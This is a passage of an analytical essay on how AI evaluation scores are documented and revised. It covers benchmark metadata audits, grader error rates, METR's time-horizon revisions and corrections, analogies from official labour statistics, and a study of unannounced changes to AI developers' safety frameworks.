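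The finding on documentation depends even more on the extraction. The median AI benchmark had 3 of its 28 fields filled (10.7%), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically generated description. Among the tests that GPT-5 took, those with a description had an average of 93% of their fields filled, compared with 11% for those without. The median AI benchmark has no description, so the 10.7% mostly reflects how far the program had got through the list. Quoting it as the share of information that test designers publish would be a mistake.

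Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of pairs of AI model and benchmark had scores from only one party. When several organisations did report the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. If these findings hold up, they suggest that a score from a single source is often several points away from what another organisation would get.

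Some of the disagreement is probably not real, though. The name-matching software was right for only 77.4% of AI benchmarks in a hand-checked sample, and it can treat two different tests as one. The paper's widest gap is for Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test, where one organisation reported 20.9% and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores could be for different models. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and it's too coarse for safety metrics. If one tester finds harmful answers 0.5% of the time and another finds them 5% of the time, the tenfold difference doesn't trigger the flag.

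In the audit, only 0.8% of safety test results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% of results on tests of AI agents. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the audit's collection consists of public results on named tests. Many of the figures in system cards come from a developer's private set of harmful requests, which outsiders can't run.

### Errors outside the margin

Readers first need to know what a score's margin of error refers to, because even a perfectly documented score can be wrong in ways the margin doesn't cover. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in an AI benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets 160 of 200 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong. Its accuracy on those questions is 80% with no uncertainty, since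 a rerun would give the same result. As an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, the 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a test without good evidence that they differ on the kind of task it represents.

Even the wider margin leaves out the effects of how the tester ran the test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for comment in January 2026, covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results. In July, government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, built on the draft. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the prompts, the reasoning effort, the safeguards in force and the company that hosts the model. Hosts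 matter because some run compressed versions of a model or allow it less text, which can make it perform noticeably worse, and adding questions to the test would not correct for this.

Elicitation, the work that testers put into drawing out a model's ability, has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report 5%, and a tester who allows 20 and counts any success will report 64%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, too little elicitation makes the model look safer than it is, and a developer can make this mistake in good faith by giving up early. Too much tuning on the same questions overstates the model's ability, because the tester ends up choosing settings that happen to suit those questions. As a starting point, the International Network suggests setting aside 20–30% of the questions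 and using them only for the final result.

Mistakes by an automatic grader are especially serious for safety metrics, because the failures are rare. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is h, the grader catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless answers, then

measured rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful (h), and 90% of harmful answers (s) and 2% of harmless ones (f) are flagged. The measured rate is then 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. A tester who knows s and f can correct the measured rate to recover h, but only as accurately as they know f. If people estimate f by checking 500 harmless answers, then however many prompts the model answers, the corrected rate will have a standard error of at least 0.7 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 1%.

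It may be more efficient for people to read everything the grader flags. At these error rates, the grader flags 288 of 10,000 answers, of which 90 are harmful, and misses ten other harmful answers. Reading the 288 takes a few days and removes all the false alarms. The missed cases are harder to find, and require people to read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed.

Graders also have biases that don't average out. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests of AI research ability, cites earlier evidence that AI graders favour longer answers, are influenced by the order in which they see answers, and possibly favour their own output. It says testers need to check for these biases in each new setting. The International Network recommends comparing the grader with human judgements on a representative sample, and keeping the grader's logs as well as the model's.

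However, this guidance mainly covers capability tests, because the International Network excludes tests of safeguards, including refusals, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The harmful-answer rates and honeypots in system cards therefore fall outside it. Much of the advice still applies to them, but a honeypot result also depends on the situation the tester invented. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should explain where their scenarios come from and how they chose them. It suggests that even organisations with sensitive data could describe their general approach. For a honeypot, this would mean publishing the kind of temptation used, how closely it resembles real work, and how often the model's output raised the possibility of a test.

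### Would anyone fill in the form?

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers have never widely adopted this kind of documentation. Their own form has a field for a link to a plan published before the test, but it is blank in every record. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) also warn that very detailed documents can overwhelm readers and exhaust the staff who maintain them.

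Software can fill in most of the fields, though. Testing software such as Inspect already logs the model, prompts, settings and scores, and Every Eval Ever has converters that turn those logs into its format. Statistical offices also reuse information they have already recorded. When Statistics Denmark set up its European reports, it arranged for staff to enter shared information once and for the software to copy it into each report, according to Colectica's *Quality Standards for SIMS, ESQRS, and ESMS SDMX*. If the log supplies the settings and counts, staff only have to write a few lines on the concept, the population, the known errors and the comparisons that readers shouldn't make.

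Those lines are easier to write while the work is going on. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that specialists document their own part of the work as they do it, that a coordinator combine their contributions, and that organisations publish both machine-readable and human-readable versions. Their templates cover the model but not the filters a company puts around it, which is a serious omission for a harmful-answer rate.

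Some entries will be blank for good reasons, and the form should show which. According to a European Commission checklist, staff who prepare European metadata files can mark an entry as restricted from publication. An AI form could similarly mark entries as "withheld", "unknown" or "not applicable". Readers could then easily distinguish a developer that withholds its biological test questions from one that never recorded its settings.

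The comparison with Europe makes forms look a little more effective than they are, because statistical offices employ people to complete them and the Commission checks the files for errors. AI developers face no equivalent check on most of their figures, so automatic logging will probably achieve more than a longer template. Even with automatic logging, a developer can still document a poor test thoroughly. Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so their site gives no grades or pass marks.

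## How should published estimates be revised?

Even a well-documented figure may have to change after publication. Statistical agencies often publish early, with incomplete data, and revise the figure once they know more. Most revisions are routine and happen because survey responses keep arriving late. In a benchmark revision (unrelated to AI benchmarks), an agency corrects a whole series against a fuller source. Agencies also have to correct mistakes.

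A reader can't tell from one changed number whether the agency learned something, fixed an error or gave in to pressure. A published revision policy makes this easier to judge, because it commits the agency in advance to which figures it will change, when, and why.

### How US job counts change

The BLS asks about 120,000 employers each month how many people are on their payrolls. It publishes a first estimate within a few weeks, updates it in each of the next two monthly reports, and then leaves it alone until a yearly benchmark revision. This table gives the estimated number of jobs added, in thousands, as the BLS reported it on five dates in 2025:

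| Month measured | 2 May | 6 June | 3 July | 1 August | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 177 | 147 | 158 | | |
| May | | 139 | 144 | 19 | |
| June | | | 147 | 14 | −13 |
| July | | | | 73 | 79 |

Statisticians call this layout a revision triangle. Each column is a vintage, meaning the figures as they stood on a given date, and each row is the history of one estimate. Building the table requires stored copies of the old vintages. The St. Louis Fed keeps them for thousands of US series in a public database called ALFRED.

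Two simple statistics summarise a triangle. If r is the later estimate minus the earlier one, and there are n revisions, then

mean revision = Σ r / n

mean absolute revision = Σ |r| / n

The mean revision measures bias, because upward and downward changes cancel out unless one direction dominates. The mean absolute revision measures the typical size of a change. The BLS's estimates for April, May and June 2025 changed by −19,000, −120,000 and −160,000 between the first and third estimates. The mean revision is about −100,000, and the mean absolute revision is about 100,000, the same size because all three changes were downward. Over the long run, the BLS's mean revision has been close to zero and its mean absolute revision roughly 50,000, so that spring was unusual, but three months are too few to establish a bias.

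On 1 August 2025, the BLS cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. It attributed the revision to late reports and recalculated seasonal factors. President Trump dismissed the agency's commissioner the same day. The cut of 57,000 to the estimate for September 2026 was an ordinary revision by comparison.

The benchmark revision corrects errors that late survey responses can't fix. A sample of existing employers doesn't include a firm that opened last month, so the BLS uses a model to estimate the net effect of openings and closures, and its estimates can drift from the true number. Once a year, the agency compares its March estimate with a near-complete count that comes mostly from employers' unemployment insurance records. Before seasonal adjustment, it lowered the March 2024 estimate by 598,000 jobs (0.4%) in February 2025 and the March 2025 estimate by 862,000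 (0.5%) in February 2026. The agency had revised both corrections down from preliminary estimates of 818,000 and 911,000 that it announced months earlier.

The BLS assumes that the error built up evenly over the year and spreads it back over the preceding months. A correction of 862,000 therefore takes about 72,000 jobs off each month's growth. This revision and the accompanying recalculation of later months cut estimated job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. An error that is tiny relative to a total of nearly 160 million jobs can still greatly change the trend, and AI capability estimates have the same problem.

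### METR's time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that tested Fable 5.1, publishes the AI measure with the best-documented revisions, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Evaluators use it to assess the risks of autonomous AI systems, and journalists use it as a general gauge of progress.

A time horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

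To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, often an expert's. Models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

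In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of the measure with version 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. It also replaced its in-house testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a widely used package from the UK AI Security Institute.

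METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 values. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Its table of changes gives both values for seven models:

| Model | Release | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
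| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The mean revision is +4% and the mean absolute revision is about 30%. The seven revisions vary so much that the standard error of the mean is around 14 percentage points, so there is no sign of an overall bias. The mean is positive only because the revisions are averaged as percentages. Halving a horizon counts as −50% and doubling it as +100%, although these are equal steps on the logarithmic scale METR uses for its chart. Averaging the ratios on that scale gives −4%.

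Estimates fell by 46% on average for the two oldest models and rose by 24% on average for the five newer ones. The mean revision is near zero, which would normally be a good sign, but only because these changes nearly cancel out. The pattern is visible in a revision triangle sorted by release date, but not in the two summary statistics.

### Why the trend became steeper

The figure that people quote most from METR's work is the doubling time, the number of days it takes for the longest horizon to double. Between any two models,

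doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart. With the old values, the horizon grew 54-fold between them, doubling every 172 days. With the new values, it grew 91-fold, doubling every 151 days. The estimated growth is faster because the revision lowered the early value and raised the late one.

METR fits a line through more models than these two, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A doubling time 21% shorter means 26% more doublings per year, so METR slightly understates the change when it describes it as 20% more rapid progress. Horizons grow about 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new rate.

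The two trend lines use overlapping but different sets of models, so some of the change could come from the choice of models rather than their revised values. Fitting a line to only the seven models in the table removes this problem, and the doubling time still falls by about a fifth, from roughly 174 days to 138. About three quarters of the steepening comes from the two versions of GPT-4. The apparent acceleration therefore comes more from METR's revised estimates for 2023 models than from new evidence about the newest systems.

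METR notes that the new doubling time is within the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but explains that the two results should have been closer than that interval allows. The interval covers what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so it is measuring a slightly different quantity, which statisticians would call a break in series.

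The change of software adds to the break. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both packages, and their horizons moved by about 20% on average, some up and some down. Some of this is random variation between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with either package. METR concludes that software explains a relatively small share of the January changes. That seems right for the trend, though 20% is a large change for anyone interested in a single model. Running the old and new methods side by side is what a statistical agency would do before switching.

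### The March 2026 correction

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the estimate dropped to about 12 hours.

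The mistake involved regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values in a statistical fit. METR meant to choose the h and β that made each model's successes and failures most likely, but its code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This penalty favoured small values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow.

Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that declines too slowly through them reaches 50% too late and makes the estimated horizon too long. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the same distortion makes the estimate too short. METR found that fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models.

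The error therefore exaggerated the trend as well as the latest values, and it affected both columns of January's table. Its effect on the doubling time was probably small. A 20% cut at the top removes about a third of a doubling, out of about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

It was also small compared with the uncertainty that METR had already published. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of those have human times that are guesses.

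After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other choices mattered. Several reasonable curves fitted to Opus 4.6's results gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When METR then counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% point to longer tasks, so removing them shortened the horizon. A measure that falls when a model does better on easy tasks clearly needs some repair, at least near the top of its range.

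METR also found that most reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons. Economists who study revisions distinguish "news" from "noise", following 1980s work by Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro on US output figures. If an agency makes the best use of its data, its revisions reflect only new information, and nobody can predict their direction. If users can predict that a particular kind of estimate will fall, the agency should lower it now. By this standard, METR's estimates for the strongest models were probably too high even after the March correction, though one outside check suggests the opposite.

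### Outside reanalyses and the November update

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so other people can reanalyze its estimates. In the earliest reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four models of progress to the version 1.1 data. The models fit the past data about equally well but produced very different forecasts. Revising past values is unlikely to show soon which forecast is right.

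METR's curve has only two parameters. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that this makes its 80% horizon depend partly on results for much harder tasks, and suggested a more flexible curve, a spline. METR had tried fitting a separate spline for each AI model, without success. In October, two Berkeley statisticians fitted one shared spline to the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). On all 12 of their measures, the shared spline predicted held-out results better than their baseline, a logistic model with one slope for all AI models.

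Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates changed substantially for six models with METR horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Estimates for the strongest models barely changed, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend.

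This may also explain January's largest revisions. For both versions of GPT-4, the old and new horizons were inside the flat region, where success hardly changes with task length, so a small change in a model's results moves the 50% point a long way. The two values that contributed most to the shorter doubling time are therefore among the least certain in the table. The 131-day figure could still be right, but this uncertainty is a good reason not to treat the drop from 165 days as a discovery about AI progress.

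The second outside check, published on 29 November, examined the human times. METR's main analysis treats these times as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. In METR's own analysis, accounting for noise in the human times could lower the top horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0% to 60%.

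The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio in the doubling-time formula, so only errors that grow or shrink with task length affect the trend. ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that the public data can't rule out. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

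Nine days before that check appeared, METR had released an update with new tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The old suite was running out of hard tasks, and since May METR had warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

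Adding longer tasks of the same kind extends the scale, but adding tasks that require judgement changes what it measures, because a model can be excellent at coding tasks with automatic checks and poor at choosing a research question. If both kinds of task go into a single horizon estimate, a model's estimate could fall even though the model hasn't changed. A statistician would keep the two kinds as separate series, or at least run several models on both the old and new suites, so that readers could see how much of any change in the estimates came from the new tasks.

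### When an old model can no longer be run

Statistical agencies link a series across a break by measuring the same thing both ways for a while. The simplest link multiplies the old values by a ratio:

linked value = old value × (new value / old value, in the overlap)

Linking works well when the ratio is stable, but in METR's table it ranges from 0.42 to 1.55. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3.5, whose old horizon was about 36 seconds. Linking it through the first GPT-4 gives 23 seconds, and through the later version, 15 seconds. Either factor may be inappropriate, because all 73 new tasks came from a suite called HCAST, not from the very short tasks that largely determine the earliest models' horizons.

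METR disclosed that its trend since 2019 combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. It did not link the two series. The doubling time was 196 days before and after the revision. Three of the earliest points were the same in both calculations, so this agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

Testers can revise a retired model's estimate if the revision needs only stored data. The March correction changed only the curve fitting, so METR could apply it to the stored results of every model, including models that nobody can run any more. A tester that replaces a faulty grader can also rescore retired models if it kept the transcripts. If it adds new tasks, however, it has no old results to rescore, so it can't update the estimates for those models.

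Even then, much of the old data stays usable. Of the original 170 tasks, METR removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, which leaves 115 that models attempted in the same form in both versions. METR could recalculate the horizon of all 33 models on those 115 tasks, using the updated human times. Price statisticians do something similar when they compare only the products on sale in both periods. The 115 tasks would include few very long ones, so they would be poor for ranking the newest models, but that matters little for GPT-3.5. Recalculating would not remove the difference in software.

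Better still, evaluators can create the overlap before old models are withdrawn. METR ran an early GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew the models. That required METR to have the new tasks ready, which won't always happen. A more dependable solution is for developers to keep retired models available to evaluators. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models, but evaluators also need someone to run them.

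A developer has less excuse for breaks in its own safety metrics, because it has the old model and both the old and new tests. At each release, it can run the previous model on the new test and publish both results. If it can't, it should leave the old figure unchanged and mark the break rather than invent earlier figures for the new test, which would look tidier but contain less information.

### Does frequent revision cost trust?

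In August 2025, the BLS made its revision on schedule, by a known method, and explained it, and the President still said the numbers had been rigged. A revision policy doesn't prevent such accusations, but the stored versions of past estimates let other people check them, for instance by looking for revisions that consistently favour one party.

The same check would be useful for AI developers. Suppose a company reports a low harmful-answer rate on launch day, when journalists are reading, and revises it upward a month later. One such revision could be chance, but if the mean revision over ten releases is clearly upward, the launch figures are biased, whether or not anyone intended it. If the company replaced the number on its website without storing the earlier vintage, nobody could calculate the revision.

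METR does well by these standards. It keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side and maintains a dated list of changes, but the list is terse. The entry for 3 March records only that METR corrected a regularisation mistake "that affected our measurements", and readers have to find the size and direction of the effect in a separate research note. Under the UK code, producers should explain the nature and scale of a revision, which would have taken one more sentence. METR also doesn't schedule its updates. That is understandable for a small organisation that can't control when companies release models, but it means every change comes as a surprise.

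Old figures also stay in circulation in the press. In February 2026 Coast FM gave the doubling time as roughly seven months. In November Newsroom America gave it as four months and attributed this to the original chart. METR's original figure was seven months, for the period since 2019, while four months matches the January 2026 version, for the period since 2023. Both numbers are genuine, but a reader who saw both reports might conclude that progress had nearly doubled in speed within the year. Printing the version and period next to the number, as in "131 days, version 1.1, models since 2023", would prevent most confusion.

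An organisation can also revise less by publishing later. METR releases an estimate only when it is confident in it, which normally takes at least one to two weeks of testing, and in May it still had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. This delay is fine for a historical chart, but for deciding whether to release a model, a rough estimate in time is usually more useful than a good one afterwards.

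Some official figures are almost never revised, because too much depends on them. In June 2025 the UK's Office for National Statistics disclosed that, because of an error in vehicle tax data, it had published an April inflation rate of 3.5% instead of 3.4%. The office left the published rate unchanged, as its policy requires, and used correct data from the next month on. Pensions, bonds and contracts refer to UK price indices, and reopening them after every correction would be disruptive.

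Safety thresholds also need some of this stability. If a developer's safety framework required extra security once a model's horizon reached 13 hours, Opus 4.6 would have crossed the threshold at 14.5 hours and dropped back below it 11 days later, when the estimate was corrected to 12 hours. The developer should probably keep the extra security, since the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours gives no good reason to relax it, but should still publish the corrected estimate. If it records which vintage of the estimate it acted on, outsiders can later judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time.

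## How can readers tell when a definition or commitment has changed?

A developer can also change the threshold itself. If the framework in the last example raised its limit from 13 hours to 20, Opus 4.6 would need no extra security at either 14.5 or 12 hours, and METR's figures would look the same. A changed definition is just as hard to see, because the figure keeps its name but measures something different. Such changes can matter more than a revision, because they affect every later figure or decision.

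### The UK claimant count

For most of the 1980s, Britain's main unemployment figure was the claimant count, the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. Benefit rules determined who was counted, so a government that tightened the rules also lowered the official unemployment figure. The table shows some of the changes. The government's estimates come from *HL Deb 05 March 1986 vol 472 cc293-4WA* (1986) in Hansard, the record of Parliament. The others come from Radical Statistics, a group of statisticians critical of how governments use figures.

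| Date | Change | Estimated effect | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Claimants sign on fortnightly | +20,000 | Government |
| November 1981 | Higher benefit for men over 60 after a year on supplementary benefit | −37,000 over a year | Government |
| October 1982 | Count covers benefit claimants instead of people registered at jobcentres | −190,000 | Government |
| June 1983 | School leavers can't claim before September | −100,000 to −200,000 | Radical Statistics |
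| March 1986 | Count comes out two weeks later, "to improve accuracy" | −40,000 to −90,000 | Radical Statistics |
| October 1986 | Stricter test of availability for work | −95,000 after a year | Radical Statistics |

These effects can't be added together, because school leavers were left out of the count only in summer and some people were affected by several changes. The count was around three million at the time, so the 1982 switch alone removed about 6% of it.

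The number of changes depends on what counts as one. In Hansard's *HC Deb 28 October 1988 vol 139 cc447-8W* (1988), a minister acknowledged "only two changes" of method since 1979, the switch of 1982 and the later publication date. The government's 1986 answer listed five changes with a discernible effect. The director of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Tim Holt, counted nine that were large enough for statisticians to recalculate the series, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 November 1996 vol 285 c21W* (1996). Radical Statistics lists 20 entries up to June 1988, but these include training schemes and a decision to stop publishing one of the figures. Nine is probably the best answer, because statisticians chose the cut-off and explained it.

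The direction of the changes is less doubtful. Radical Statistics gives figures for 17 of its entries, and 16 of those lower the count or the rate. The group had a political point to make, but its estimate for the 1982 switch, 170,000 to 190,000, is no higher than the one in Hansard.

Government statisticians responded by publishing, from July 1985, a seasonally adjusted series that recalculated earlier months on the current coverage. Employment Gazette's *Historical Supplement No. 1* (1989) printed this series and cited seven articles on how the figures were compiled and changed. Readers could follow the trend, but only on the newer and mostly narrower coverage.

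When an MP asked what the count would be under the 1979 rules, Holt declined to estimate it because he would have had to speculate about how people would have behaved. This is a real difficulty, since statisticians can remove a group from old records, but people who never made a claim leave no record to add back. Still, his refusal looks a little one-sided, because the ONS later published a series going back to 1971 that estimates how many people would have claimed Jobseeker's Allowance, a benefit that began in 1996.

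The unemployment measure that became the main one comes from the Labour Force Survey and doesn't depend on benefit rules. Statisticians survey people directly and apply the International Labour Organisation's definition. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 26 July 1999 vol 336 cc123-4W* (1999), they had used the same definition since 1984, and moved from annual to quarterly figures in 1992 and to monthly figures in April 1998.

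The claimant count still exists alongside the survey. ONS notes that it tends to be much lower, partly because people who want part-time work generally can't claim. Its coverage changed again after 2013, when ONS began adding claimants of a new benefit, Universal Credit. This raised the count because Universal Credit requires more people to look for work.

### Advance notice and overlapping series

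Agencies now warn users before they change a method, as the UK code requires. The Retail Prices Index is an extreme example. In November 2020 the UK Statistics Authority and the Treasury announced that the index would adopt the methods of another inflation measure, CPIH, in February 2030. The change will probably lower measured inflation, and with it the payments on some government bonds, so investors got more than nine years' notice.

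Agencies also run old and new methods side by side. Before the BLS introduced a new household questionnaire in January 1994, it tried the questions for 18 months on a separate sample of about 12,000 households. The trial suggested that the new questions would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, but later analysis found that the redesign had little effect on the rate. A side-by-side comparison can therefore mislead if the trial differs from the main survey in other ways.

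### How much do AI developers announce?

AI developers rewrite their safety frameworks fairly often. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers could learn about each rewrite from the developer's own account. The study collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including nine files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Only seven developers had more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

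A commitment here is a statement that ties the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the changelog or announcement would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

| Code | What the reader learns | Example |
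|---|---|---|
| Announced | The change and its direction | Meta reported that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| Partially announced | The commitment or its general class, without the direction or substance | Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
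| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI reduced a promise of access for outside researchers and governments to a discretionary clause, which none of its twelve changelog items mentions |

The two rates differ in how they treat partial announcements:

strict silent revision rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ material changes

lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ material changes

Eight of the pairs came with an account of the changes. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups as unannounced, is therefore 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%.

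The DeepMind case shows that changing a few words can change which models a threshold covers. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new one covers a model that "has been used" to accelerate it from "historical rates". The doubling was only an example, so the removal of "can" may matter more. A model that could speed up research but has not yet been used to do so no longer crosses the threshold.

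Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so those 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes. Weakening a commitment isn't always a mistake. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use this as an excuse.

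Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore mentioned the general area of a change about as often for weakened commitments as for strengthened ones, but they made the direction of the change clear less often for weakened ones. This is less serious than hiding the change, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

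### How solid are these rates?

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and Claude models did all the reliability checks, even though Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote the frameworks that supply 165 of the 392 changes. Two of the models recoded a sample of 50 cases. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

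Most of the disagreement was about whether to count a change as "announced" or "partially announced". The two models' strict rates for the sample were only 3 to 6 points below Zhu's, so the 64% is probably not far off. But the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends entirely on where the line between those two categories is drawn. The lenient rate has a different problem, which is that it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases.

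The rate also depends on whether one counts commitments or sections. If a developer changes five commitments in one section of a framework and announces one, four changes are unannounced, but a reader would at least know that the section had changed. When Zhu counted sections and treated each as announced if any change in it was, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Eight pairs is also a very small sample. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of them, and a result of seven or more would occur about 3.5% of the time if each pair were a coin toss. But four pairs had four or fewer strengthenings to compare, and in one the gap was only 2 points. The study can't establish whether itemised changelogs work better than prose announcements (61% against 70% by the strict standard), and Zhu acknowledges that it includes no comparison with other regulated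 industries.

The rates also leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Treating its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The rates also exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. Treating the changes in those revisions as disclosed would lower both rates.

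### Justifying a change and listing it

California's law on frontier AI gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and "a justification for that modification". The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), doesn't define a material modification. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general description can satisfy both the law and the code, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before the California law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for later ones. There are too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

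A redline would meet the proposed duty almost automatically. Zhu traced one redline in full, for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It marked all five material changes, including two that the written summaries left silent under the strict standard. Neither the redline nor the summaries gave the direction of those two changes. Zhu still counts redlined revisions as having zero silent changes, which is generous because the strict standard requires prose that gives the direction.

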